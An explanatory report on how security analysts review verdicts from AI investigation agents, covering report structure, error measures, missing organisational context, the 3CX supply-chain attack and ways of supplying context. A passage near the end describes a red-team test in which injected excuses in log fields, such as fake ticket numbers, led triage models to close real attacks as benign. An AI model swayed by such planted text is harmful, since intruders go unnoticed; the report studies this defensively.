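# Human review of AI security investigations, and what the AI does not know about the organisation

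## What an AI security investigation contains and what the reviewer is asked to judge

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and investigates any it finds. Many SOCs now give part of that work to an investigation agent, a language model that chooses and runs queries over the organisation's logs in several steps, then writes a report with a verdict of malicious, benign or undetermined. In human review, an analyst checks the report and accepts or overturns it. How much this check can achieve depends on what the report contains and on whether the analyst is approving a conclusion, an argument or a response.

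### From alert to case

Firewalls, laptops, servers and sign-in systems all keep logs, and most SOCs gather these in one searchable store, the SIEM (security information and event management system). Detection rules check the logs and raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a burst of failed logins. Users also report suspicious activity. In a survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, user reports triggered a response at 77% of respondents' SOCs, compared with 86% for alerts from security software on individual machines (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

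An alert means only that something matched a detection rule. An analyst first triages it, deciding whether to close it or investigate. To investigate, the analyst opens a case, which is a file for the related alerts, query results and notes. The analyst works on the case until the evidence supports closing it or handing it to incident responders. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders that no rule has caught.

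*Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) describes how junior analysts learned what normal looked like by working the same phishing lure dozens of times. AI agents are now taking over much of this repetitive casework, and analysts report spending more of their day reviewing what the AI produced.

AI investigation agents are attractive because SOCs have few staff for the number of alerts they receive. The baseline SOC in SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) has ten full-time staff and operates around the clock, which leaves about two on duty at any hour. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, while Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports upwards of 3,000 at enterprises. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, cites a Dropzone AI survey in which 55%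 of alerts were never investigated. Dropzone AI sells an investigation agent, so it has an interest in that number being large, but many alerts would realistically go uninvestigated without an agent.

### One alert, followed through an agent

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a small agent and published its prompts and samples of its output, which makes it a good example to follow. The alert concerns a web server and reads only "Suspicious behaviour". The agent also receives an overview of the network log, with counts of events and the busiest source and destination addresses.

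The model then chooses up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and must pick keywords for searching the plain-text logs. Ordinary code runs the queries over a half-hour window, returning at most five rows for each. In a second call, the model summarises the results. In a third, it reads only that summary and either gives the verdict or sends the case back for more evidence, which this design allows only once.

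In the published sample, the keyword search found 286 failed logins, all for a user named "daryl" and from the address 127.0.0.1. The verdict was "malicious", with a confidence of 0.9, on the grounds that somebody was trying one password after another. The agent's recommended next steps included resetting daryl's password immediately.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times each on logs from an attack, and 100 times each on logs from a quiet period on the same server. Given only the alert and the overview, no model ever called the attack malicious. With the queries, the models called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs. Seven of the 400 attack runs ended in a benign verdict, and two of the 400 quiet runs ended in a malicious one. The verdict therefore depended on the evidence the agent retrieved. But the test covered only one attack and one invented alert, and the models were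 small and cheap even then, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a current product errs.

Commercial reports have mostly the same parts. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* lists a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation, a timeline of the steps taken and suggested next steps. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average. The agent stops investigating if its first assessment rates an alert as low risk, so two benign verdicts from the same product can follow very different amounts of investigation.

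### Records, inferences and assumptions

A report of this kind is written as continuous prose, which a reviewer has to separate into its parts. The sample about daryl has these parts.

| Statement | What it is | How a reviewer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The log holds 286 failed logins for daryl | Record | Run the search again |
| They all came from 127.0.0.1 | Record | Read the log lines |
| Somebody was guessing daryl's password | Inference | Look for another cause of the same lines |
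| No legitimate program on the server logs in as daryl | Assumption, unstated | Ask whoever runs the server |
| Confidence is 0.9 | The model's own estimate | Compare past scores with past results |

Strictly speaking, even the figure of 286 is only the model's copy of a record until the reviewer can trace the sentence to the query and its result.

The attempts came from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to refer to itself, so they came either from the server or through a program on it that forwards outside traffic. A scheduled job with an out-of-date password could produce very similar log lines. In this dataset the attack was real and the verdict was right, but the published sample does not mention the possibility of a scheduled job, and nothing quoted in it would rule one out.

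Eilertsen and colleagues describe the confidence score as just an output from the model, meant to guide the model's own decision. The score can change without any new evidence. In their samples, the likelihood of network scanning is 0.5 in the summary and 0.7 in the verdict, with the same justification word for word. Google's score may well be better founded. *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025), a post by a Google staff member, describes it as a measure of certainty based on the available corroborating evidence. Because the score depends on available evidence, a fact that appears in no log cannot lower it.

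Experienced readers of SOC reports want to see how the analyst reached the conclusion. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a good report. The practitioners asked for a clear bottom line, explicit assumptions and constraints, the role of each machine involved, and evidence linked to the conclusion closely enough for a third party to reproduce the reasoning. They complained about reports that never explain how the analyst examined the possibility that the activity was innocent. One said that reports often just list addresses, leaving the reader to find out what those systems are for.

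### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

Set the verdict against the truth and there are four possibilities.

| | Agent's verdict: malicious | Agent's verdict: benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity was malicious** | Attack caught | Missed attack (false negative) |
| **Activity was harmless** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct benign closure |

The term "false positive" has more than one meaning. When SOC staff call an alert a "false positive", they mean that the detection rule was wrong, and an agent that gives the alert this label may be right. In the table, a "false positive" is an error by the agent. Google's labels have different meanings again. WendyWillner defines "True Positive" as a case that warrants further human review and "False Positive" as one without substantial evidence to support it, so calling a case a "False Positive" is a weaker claim than calling it harmless.

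Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. An agent that calls every alert benign is right 9,900 times, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses all 100 attacks. A second agent catches 95 of the attacks and raises false alarms on 198 (2%) of the harmless alerts. It is right 9,797 times, so its accuracy is lower, at just under 98%, but any SOC would prefer it because it misses only five attacks.

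Recall and precision show the difference between the two agents. Recall is the share of real attacks that an agent catches, which is 0% for the do-nothing agent and 95% for the other. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, which for the second agent is 95 out of 293, or 32%. The second agent also closes 9,707 alerts as benign, five of them wrongly, so a reviewer who reread its closures at random would read about 1,900 for each missed attack they found.

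In practice, attacks can account for a far smaller share of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 10,000 alerts contain one attack, the do-nothing agent is 99.99% accurate, and the better agent produces about 200 false alarms for one real case.

An undetermined verdict fits none of the four categories, and how the tester counts it can greatly change the result. When Eilertsen and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, it answered "uncertain" on all 100 quiet runs. They scored this as 0% accuracy, although the model had raised no false alarms. Outside the laboratory, accuracy is also harder to measure because nobody supplies the correct verdicts. According to WendyWillner, Google compares the agent's verdict with a human expert's on the same alert, so its "accuracy" is agreement with people,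 who can also be wrong.

Few teams track the more informative measures, precision and recall. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) surveyed 536 security and IT professionals and found that 45% track the time and cost that AI saves, 37% track precision and only 25% track recall. A team that tracks only its workload could be satisfied with something close to the do-nothing agent, at least until an incident occurs.

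### Verdict, reasoning, action

A reviewer who approves an investigation may be confirming the verdict (this was an attack), the reasoning (these failed logins show it) or the action (reset daryl's password).

An investigation can easily get one of the verdict, reasoning and action right and another wrong. For instance, an agent may correctly conclude that a server was compromised but cite failed logins that came from a broken script, when the intruder entered another way. A reviewer who checks only the verdict will pass that report, and the same reasoning will produce a false alarm on the next server with a broken script and no intruder. The verdict and reasoning may also both be sound while the action is harmful. If a billing system logs in as daryl, for example, the reset stops the billing.

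The analyst best able to judge whether a verdict is correct may not have the authority to approve the response to it. One practitioner who reviewed Okada and colleagues' checklist objected that a SOC's job is to assess, not to prescribe concrete response actions.

Software can link the three again. According to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*, the agent's verdict and confidence score can drive later steps in a playbook, a scripted sequence of responses. If the playbook runs without a pause, a reviewer who accepts the verdict also accepts the action. Google Cloud promises in *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* that analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". It is less clear whether closing an alert counts as one, because it looks like doing nothing. But once an alert is closed as benign, nobody has a reason to look at that activity again, and if the verdict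 was wrong, the intruder stays.

### Use and reliability in late 2026

Estimates of AI use in SOCs range from 1% to 79%, mostly because they measure different things. Crowley's 79% includes any AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% of respondents had made them part of a defined workflow. Bromiley found 78% actively using AI for security, but the sample included only organisations that were using it or planning to.

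Adoption figures are lower for agents specifically. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports an October survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams were using agents, 20% were piloting them, 35% were considering them for the next one to two years and 20% had no plans. In the Dropzone AI survey that Kelly reports, from November, 39% used AI for autonomous investigations. The lowest figure is from the research firm Gartner, which in June put market penetration at 1% to 5% for stand-alone SOC agents, against 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside products that teams already own, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*. Flashpoint's 25% seems the safest figure for agents of any kind, though it may include teams whose agents only look things up or rank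 alerts. Agents can run at scale where they are deployed. Google's had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June, according to the company announcement reported in TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

The SANS AI survey is the fullest source on reliability, but it covered AI security tools in general, only a tenth of its respondents were SOC analysts, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. In the survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in detecting or responding to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. When asked how often an AI tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction in the past 12 months, 32% answered never, 23% one to five times, 20% six to ten, 13% eleven to twenty and 9% more than twenty. These answers include only the errors people noticed, so a team that had accepted a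 missed attack and never found out would also answer "never".

Zorz reports that more than nine in ten of the 500 SOC staff surveyed by the automation company Swimlane nonetheless said they could spot an incorrect or incomplete recommendation, but the survey did not test whether they could.

Their trust in the AI varies with the task. In Bromiley's survey, 49% were confident in letting AI classify threats without a human, 37% in letting it triage alerts, and 30% in letting it confirm that a threat is real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical*, Bromiley says this is because the tools are good at structured problems and weak at "novel, context-dependent calls". Deciding whether daryl's failed logins came from an intruder or a forgotten script is one such call.

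## How missing organisational context leads to wrong conclusions

Whoever runs the web server could probably say within a minute whether a script there logs in as daryl, but the login records may never show it. An alert's organisational context consists of facts like this about people, systems, planned changes and normal practice. A context gap is an organisational fact that would change the verdict but the agent lacks, has wrong or did not look up.

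These gaps matter because legitimate work produces many of the same patterns as an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for an alert whose rule has correctly matched something suspicious, but where the activity is legitimate in that environment. An investigator can properly dismiss such an alert only after checking the local context. An agent that dismisses these alerts without checking will usually be right, because most alerts are harmless, but it will also dismiss real attacks that look the same.

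### Changes, people, systems and habits

Planned changes cause some of the most convincing false alarms. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), an opinion piece for a Russian security site, gives the example of a new service appearing on ten servers at the same moment. An intruder spreading through the network could cause this, but so could an engineer with an approved installation request. Antipov argues that where engineers install first and tell people later, the AI agent has nothing to compare the activity with, so it will either raise alarms endlessly or one day mistake a real attack for engineers' work. A reviewer would see that the agent's report relies entirely on the pattern and includes no query to the change calendar. If the ten servers all do the same job and the installation began exactly on the hour, someone may well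 have planned it.

Logs identify accounts, but the agent often has no information about the person behind one. A database administrator in her first week copies customer tables to a new server. With no job title and only four days of history, the agent may mistake a migration for theft. Accounts of former employees lead to the opposite and worse error, in which the agent dismisses a real threat. An employee leaves on Friday, nobody disables the account, and on Monday somebody signs in to it from the usual city with the right password. The sign-in log looks normal, so the agent closes the alert as benign. A reviewer should be wary of any report that refers to "the user" throughout but never gives the person's job, manager or employment status.

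When the agent does not know what a machine is for, its severity rating and recommended response are usually affected more than its verdict. Antipov notes that the same suspicious activity calls for different measures on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a system that handles payments. An agent that treats them alike might take the payment system offline over a minor infection, or leave the backup server until next week. Two signs of this problem are a list of addresses that doesn't explain what the systems are for, which Okada and colleagues' interviewees complained about, and a severity rating copied unchanged from the original alert.

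Without a baseline, the agent cannot tell an unusual event from a routine one. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) quotes a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging the company's backup jobs as suspicious. The jobs sent large encrypted transfers at night, which also looks like data theft. The small agent that Eilertsen and colleagues built searched a half-hour window, in which a nightly job and a one-off theft look identical. Reports with this fault use words such as "unusual" or "excessive" without comparing the activity to an earlier period. A reviewer can make that comparison by looking at the same hour on the previous thirty nights. But a regular pattern shows only that something runs on a schedule. If an intruder has been sending data out every night for two months, those transfers are part of the baseline too, so the owner of the backups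 has to confirm that the transfers are theirs.

### Silent logs, wrong clocks and duplicate names

Some gaps are in the logs themselves. A log source can stop reporting because a disk filled up, a licence expired or an attacker switched it off. The agent then searches for outgoing connections, gets no rows back and reports that the program made none. Antipov writes that if the network log never arrived, even a powerful model cannot tell whether the suspicious program contacted an outside server.

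Data sources that stop reporting are common in SOCs. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. Analysts there regularly traced machines that had stopped reporting properly to the security platform. They pulled each machine's status from the vendor, matched it against internal databases and emailed the owners of those marked "not reporting" or "stale".

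Agents handle empty results badly even when the logs are working. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM and gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts to investigate. When the agents' searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which concerns agents that diagnose software outages, describes a related failure in which an agent abandons a whole source of evidence after one failed or empty query.

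Reviewers look for the phrase "no evidence of" without a count of the records the source delivered during that period. To check such a claim, they ask for any record from the same source and machine in the same hour. If a busy web server has no network records at all between two and three in the morning, the log is missing data, and the reviewer also has to explain why.

An agent can put events in the wrong order if it doesn't know which time zone each log uses. Suppose a remote-access gateway records local time, which is two hours ahead of the universal time used by a file server, and neither log gives its time zone. An employee connects at 14:00 and opens a file at 14:05, but the file server records 12:05. In the agent's timeline, somebody used the account almost two hours before its owner connected, so the agent infers that the password was stolen. The same offset can hide an attack, because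 an agent that searches only within half an hour of an alert will miss the related records on the other machine. Reviewers should suspect a clock difference when effects appear before their causes or when gaps between events are a whole number of hours.

The agent can also misread identifiers. One person may appear as an email address in one log, a short username in another and an administrator account in a third, and the agent may treat them as three people. Or a network address may belong to an accountant's laptop in the morning and a contractor's in the afternoon, and the agent may attribute both people's activity to one person, who then looks suspicious. *SherAgent* (2026) sorts missing log data into missing relationships, missing entities and missing attributes, and describes how investigators can sometimes restore them, for instance by reading a program's command line or inferring an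 attribute from older records. A report should mark these repairs as inferences. When a report links an address to a named person, the reviewer should look for the record that shows how the address was assigned at that time.

### Context that used to be true

Giving the agent an inventory or a staff list closes some of these gaps, but some entries will be out of date. For example, a server may still be listed as a test machine after it has gone into production. Similarly, the company may have moved its vulnerability scanner without removing the exception for the scanner's old address. If that address now belongs to somebody's laptop and the laptop starts probing the network, the agent will find the exception and close the alert.

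An outdated fact is in one way worse than a missing one, because the report can cite a source for it. Hahn and colleagues found that asset data was spread over several systems and often inconsistent, so two agents could cite different databases and reach opposite verdicts about the same machine. The signs that a report relies on outdated facts are an undated context statement, an owner who has left the organisation, or a change ticket closed weeks before the activity began.

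### True facts that reassure wrongly: 3CX in 2023

A correct, up-to-date fact can still lead to the wrong verdict. The best-documented case involves 3CX, a maker of business phone software that says it has more than 600,000 customers.

The campaign began in late 2022, when a 3CX employee installed a tampered copy of a discontinued trading program. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), this let the attackers into the company, where they altered the systems that build its Windows and Mac desktop apps. Customers therefore received the malicious versions as ordinary updates from 3CX. The security company Huntress (2023) found that the malicious Windows program carried 3CX's signature, dated 13 March.

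On 22 March, SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX app. Its software, which watches what programs do once they run, quarantined the installers. That day a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other antivirus products were doing the same. The post listed SentinelOne's reasons, including shellcode (small pieces of machine code typical of break-ins) and code injected into other programs' memory. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* reports that other customers were getting the alerts too, and that they wrote exceptions for the app because it was a signed program from a trusted manufacturer. On 28 March, a 3CX support employee joined the discussion and recommended that customers contact SentinelOne. When a customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne itself, the employee replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call.

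3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later explained in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* why the company had not acted. Security products flag internet phone apps quite often, he said, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. It checked again a few days later with the same result, according to an email from Galea quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

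The app did come from 3CX, products like it did set off false alarms, and VirusTotal did clear it. But a signature only identifies who released a file. A history of false alarms makes another one more likely, but it doesn't explain why a phone app would inject code into other programs. The second VirusTotal check added very little because it largely repeated the first.

The error was not obvious at the time. Huntress describes early confusion over whether the antivirus alerts were legitimate. Palo Alto Networks, whose product also blocked the update, writes that its researchers took almost a day to work out why. A customer reading the forum on 22 March could not have proved an attack, but could have left the case undetermined and the app in quarantine. Adding an exception instead let the program run and stopped further warnings about it.

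The program's behaviour settled the question. On 29 March CrowdStrike (2023) reported that the signed app was contacting servers controlled by attackers and installing further malicious software, and that in a few cases a person was operating the victim's computer by hand. Its analysts found an encryption key in the installer that matched one from a campaign of 7 March, which the company attributed to a North Korean group. Huntress found that one of the malicious files carried a Microsoft signature and contained a hidden, encrypted program. That program waited seven days before making any network contact (MITRE's entry gives a random delay of one to four weeks). A clean network log from that period would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the app was safe.

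Asking 3CX, the software's vendor, would not have helped either. A week after the warnings began, it was still referring customers to SentinelOne. In its security alert, 3CX then attributed the problem to a library bundled into the app, but according to MITRE's later account, the attackers were inside the company's build systems.

People made these mistakes, but an investigation agent could make them from the same facts: a list of approved software, a valid signature and a clean VirusTotal result. A reviewer can spot the error when a benign verdict explains who made the program but not the behaviour that raised the alert.

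Responding to the malicious app also required context. Huntress sent 2,783 incident reports about it but decided not to cut off the affected computers automatically, because that could have taken its customers' phones offline.

### What a missing change ticket is worth

How far should one fact move a verdict? Bayes' rule gives the answer when the analyst can estimate how common the fact is among malicious and among benign cases. Suppose that 2% of alerts of a certain type are malicious. An approved change ticket exists for 60% of the benign cases and for 5% of the malicious ones, where an attacker happened to strike during planned work or hid behind it. If the agent finds a ticket, the probability that the alert is malicious is

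(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.60) = 0.001 / 0.589 ≈ 0.2%

The same calculation in whole alerts, for 10,000 of them:

| Result of the ticket check | Malicious | Benign | Probability of malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket found | 10 | 5,880 | 0.2% |
| Searched, no ticket found | 190 | 3,920 | 4.6% |
| Not checked | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

If nobody looks for a ticket, the probability that the alert is an attack stays at 2%. Finding a ticket cuts that probability to about a twelfth, while finding none more than doubles it. Even then, over 95% of alerts without a ticket are harmless, so a missing ticket is a good reason to keep investigating but a poor reason to announce an attack.

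An agent can write "no associated change ticket" whether it searched the ticket system or never opened it. The probability is 4.6% if it searched and 2% if it didn't, but the reviewer can't tell which applies. The agent therefore has to report "not found" and "not checked" as different results. A search that timed out, or that the agent had no permission to run, counts as "not checked".

The quality of the search matters too. If the agent searches under an old server name and misses half the tickets, finding nothing raises the probability only to about 2.8%, which is hardly better than not looking. An agent can also accept tickets that match too loosely. Suppose it accepts any ticket for the same server in the same week, and 70% of benign cases and 30% of malicious ones have such a ticket. Finding one then lowers the probability only to about 0.9%. So the reviewer needs to see where the agent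 searched, which name and dates it used, and whether the ticket covers this action on this machine at this time.

The 3CX signature can be put through the same arithmetic. A clean build from 3CX carries a valid signature, and so did the malicious one. If the question is whether 3CX's own release is malicious, the signature is equally likely either way, and a 2% probability stays at 2%. (The signature would help against a different threat, a stranger's program posing as 3CX.)

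People also confuse "not checked" with "harmless". In 3CX's *False positive EDR System Alert*, an undated thread on the company's forum, staff asked for details of an alert that ESET's antivirus had raised about the desktop app, but received none. They then marked the case as a false positive, saying they had received no updates and no similar reports, neither of which showed what the app had done.

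Hahn and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of guesswork in a tool that drafts incident reports. They instructed the model to write "Not available in provided data" instead of inferring a missing field. This is better than a guess, but the reader still can't tell whether anybody looked beyond the data provided.

### Context gap or reasoning error?

An agent can also make a reasoning error, reaching the wrong verdict even though it has enough evidence for the right one. In *SecLog-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over security logs, models had to recognise the stage an attack had reached. They often missed evidence of the attack's consequences that was visible in the logs. Depending on the model, they failed to recognise between 53.7% and 92.6% of the cases that had reached the result stage.

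To tell a context gap from bad reasoning, a reviewer can set the agent's conclusion aside and read only the records it retrieved. If a careful colleague would reach a different verdict from those records alone, the agent reasoned badly. If the colleague would agree with the agent, or couldn't decide, the reviewer should ask what fact would change the answer and where somebody could find it. If the fact is in the ticket system or a personnel file, or only an engineer knows it, this is a context gap. If the fact was in the logs but the agent never searched for it, the investigation was incomplete, and a better query would have found it.

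*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly judged some activity malicious, with a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as its "most damning evidence". An intruder could use such a task to hide their activity, or an administrator could use it to free up disk space. If the retrieved records showed that the task only deleted files more than thirty days old, the agent made a reasoning error by relying on the name. If those records did not show what the task deleted, but its settings were in the logs, the agent should have fetched the settings. If the settings fit either explanation, somebody has to ask the server's administrator.

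That work examined 19 false positives that were common across the models it tested. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of processes, scripts or tasks, and in 17 they often cited the order of events in their explanations. Only four involved activity that would be hard to label confidently without outside context. The share is probably higher in a working SOC, because researchers need test cases with known answers and tend to build ones that can mostly be resolved from the logs.

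Many failures combine missing context with other errors. *SherAgent* analysed nearly 200 failed investigations by a simple language-model agent and found that irrelevant records led the model to overlook critical events or follow the wrong branch, while unreasonable restrictions in its queries produced useless searches. An agent that starts down the wrong branch never reaches the question that would have revealed the missing context.

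Asking the agent to reconsider its decision is a poor way to find out what went wrong. Two of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested reviewed their own decisions before finishing. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and the other corrected 25 but overturned 132. These reviews often reinterpreted evidence the agent already had, which cannot supply missing context such as a change ticket.

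### Why practitioners blame their own SOCs

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants included analysts, security engineers, managers and red teamers (people who test an organisation by attacking it with its permission), and all had used language models. They listed possible uses for the models, rated each use for impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design.

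The practitioners liked language models for writing reports and summarising news of threats. They rated using them to analyse incidents as valuable but not yet feasible, and one of the main reasons was that the models lacked organisation-specific knowledge. One analyst had tried a model for triage and found it too generic for customers' unusual systems. An engineer who had used one to write detection rules found that it lacked knowledge of the products and mixed things up. A red teamer explained that a model on its own lacks information about the environment in which an alert occurred, which is crucial for telling a false alarm from a real attack.

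About half of the participants attributed unreliable output to inadequate context, and several of them blamed their own side for it. One engineer cited "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another described customers whose many security products worked badly together, were poorly configured or had not yet been installed. An agent connected to these products will be missing information whichever model it runs on. Almost everyone mentioned retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, but only one participant reported using it.

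Some of their experience supports this diagnosis. One participant couldn't make sense of a log from an unfamiliar wireless controller, but got useful help from the model by giving it the device's documentation along with the log. Hahn and colleagues saw the reverse in their SOC, where a vendor's AI tool for writing queries had limited access to the company's own logs and produced little beyond what the online documentation contained.

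Thurner and colleagues caution, however, that their participants know SOCs better than they know language models and may have misjudged the causes of some failures. Several admitted they did not understand how the models worked. The sample consisted of volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and the interviews centred on general-purpose models, the earliest of which are now nearly two years old. Participants also disagreed with each other. One analyst thought the limit lay in the model, which "can puzzle well" but has no idea of the motive.

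Tsegai and colleagues' test is the best evidence against blaming the SOC alone. Their agents had a working SIEM with the relevant activity in it, yet all five designs dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors during reconnaissance, and a busy analyst might close many of those too. But a redesigned agent with the same model and logs missed only 3.1%. Much of the trouble therefore lay in how the original agents gathered and weighed evidence. The practitioners seem to have underrated this kind of failure.

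Thurner and colleagues make a stronger case about alerts like the nightly backup. A better-organised agent or a stronger model might notice that the transfers happen every night and go to the same place, but it would still need a record or a person to confirm that the destination belongs to the company. They expect organisational problems like this to remain even after models overcome their current limits.

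## Giving the agent organisational context and measuring the effect

A SOC can connect its agent to the records that hold these facts, such as the ticket system, the staff directory and the notes on earlier cases. Two companies that have done this in their own SOCs report large improvements, one in how often its analysts agreed with the agent and the other in the share of alerts that were false alarms. Either figure can improve while the agent misses more attacks, so it matters how each company arrived at its number.

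### What each source can settle

| Source | What it can settle | How it goes stale or wrong | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation guide (notes attached to a detection rule) | Which innocent causes are common for this alert and how to check for them | The software changes but nobody rewrites the guide, so the error affects every alert from that rule | Low, unless it names people |
| Staff records | Whether the account's owner still works there and whether the activity fits the job | New roles and contractors' end dates arrive late | High: they reveal planned departures and job changes |
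| Asset list | What a machine does, who owns it and what an outage would cost | Machines change purpose, or appear under two names | Moderate: it links devices to people |
| Change tickets | Whether somebody approved this action on this machine at this time | Engineers skip the ticket, finish late or describe the work too broadly | Low, though some contain customer details |
| Past cases | How often this rule has fired harmlessly, and why | A wrong closure becomes a precedent | High: old suspicions about named employees stay on file |
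| Internal messages | Whether a team discussed the work | Plans change after the message, or an intruder writes it from a stolen account | Very high: people discuss health, pay and colleagues |
| Code | What a script or service is supposed to do | The running version differs from the stored one | Low for staff, but code can contain passwords |

Each source supports only a narrow conclusion. A staff record can show that the administrator copying customer tables is new to the job, but not that anybody asked her to copy them, so the agent still needs to check the ticket or ask her manager.

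Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of removing some of these records. The test simulated a company of 200 people, with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Without the device inventory, one conventional detection system raised 51 false alarms a day instead of 31, because it no longer linked a person's laptop to their account and raised alarms about both. Without the on-call schedule, a set of detection rules raised 76 instead of 67. Removing the registry of software builds made no measurable difference, since other logs held the same information.

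These conventional systems still caught about as many attacks as before, but a language model depended more on the records. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite triaged alerts without the tables that link people, devices and services, the share of attacks that reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms.

Anyone who can write to a source the agent reads can influence its verdict. Canale had another model play the attacker and write text into fields that a real attacker would control, such as a command line or the justification for a request. The attacker saw each verdict and could try again. Within eight attempts, it got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the attacks that the model had not already closed without the added text. Gemini 4, a stronger model, closed 17% within four attempts. Crude instructions such as "classify as benign" rarely worked, but the models did accept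 plausible excuses, including a ticket number and a claim that engineers had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix. An agent should therefore treat a ticket number in a log as unverified until it has looked the ticket up in the ticket system. Chat messages need the same caution, because an intruder who has taken over an employee's account can announce maintenance that nobody planned.

More data can also make answers worse. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests agents that answer questions about attacks by querying security logs. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.248 when it had to search the full log history instead of only the records for each incident. The drop was small, but most questions mentioned a time, which made the extra records easier to ignore. *ContextBuddy* (2025) takes a more selective approach by suggesting which context an analyst should look at, though its developers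 tested it only on simulated analysts and non-experts.

Privacy can determine which models a SOC uses. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) built a triage agent using alerts from a large company's SOC. The alert data could not leave the company, so they ruled out models that run on a vendor's servers and used DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.6, which a company can run itself. Running a model in-house protects the data from outsiders but not from curious colleagues. A SOC can reduce that risk by having the agent's lookups return an answer instead of a record. To judge a sign-in, the agent may need to know only whether the person was employed on that date.

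### How Elastic rebuilt its agent

Elastic sells search and security software and tests new versions in its own SOC. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes an early triage agent that saw only the current alert and the logs. By Elastic's measure, the agent's verdicts were right about 60% of the time. The agent also added a long summary to every case, but analysts stopped reading the summaries because working the case themselves was quicker than reading a paragraph that might be wrong.

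Elastic kept the same model, which it does not name, and changed the information the model received. Ordinary queries now collect most of the context before any agent starts, because they are faster and cheaper than an agent for predictable lookups. They fetch the rule's investigation guide, which detection engineers wrote and which sometimes has a separate part for the AI. They also fetch the user's details from Workday, a personnel system, and flag anyone who joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90 or works in a higher-risk department such as the help desk. For cases that analysts closed under the same rule in the last 30 days, they fetch the analyst's verdict and summary, the AI's verdict and any note that the AI was wrong.

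Three agents then work in turn:

- **The Pattern Finder** compares the alert with the past cases and the user's details. It reports what percentage of recent cases were harmless, whether the activity is rare, and whether the severity should change. It can't run queries.
- **The Investigation Agent** receives that report, the guide and the alert. It follows the guide where there is one, runs its own queries and gives a verdict with a confidence score. It must also state whether its findings match the Pattern Finder's.
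- **The Summarizer** turns the results into a comment for the case and for Slack, the company's chat system. It makes no decisions of its own.

Elastic divided the work this way because a cost analysis found that several agents used far fewer tokens than one agent with many skills. Elastic also argues that an agent without tools is safe from injected text meant to override its behaviour. Removing the tools limits what such text can make the agent do, but a plausible excuse in an old case could still sway the agent's conclusion.

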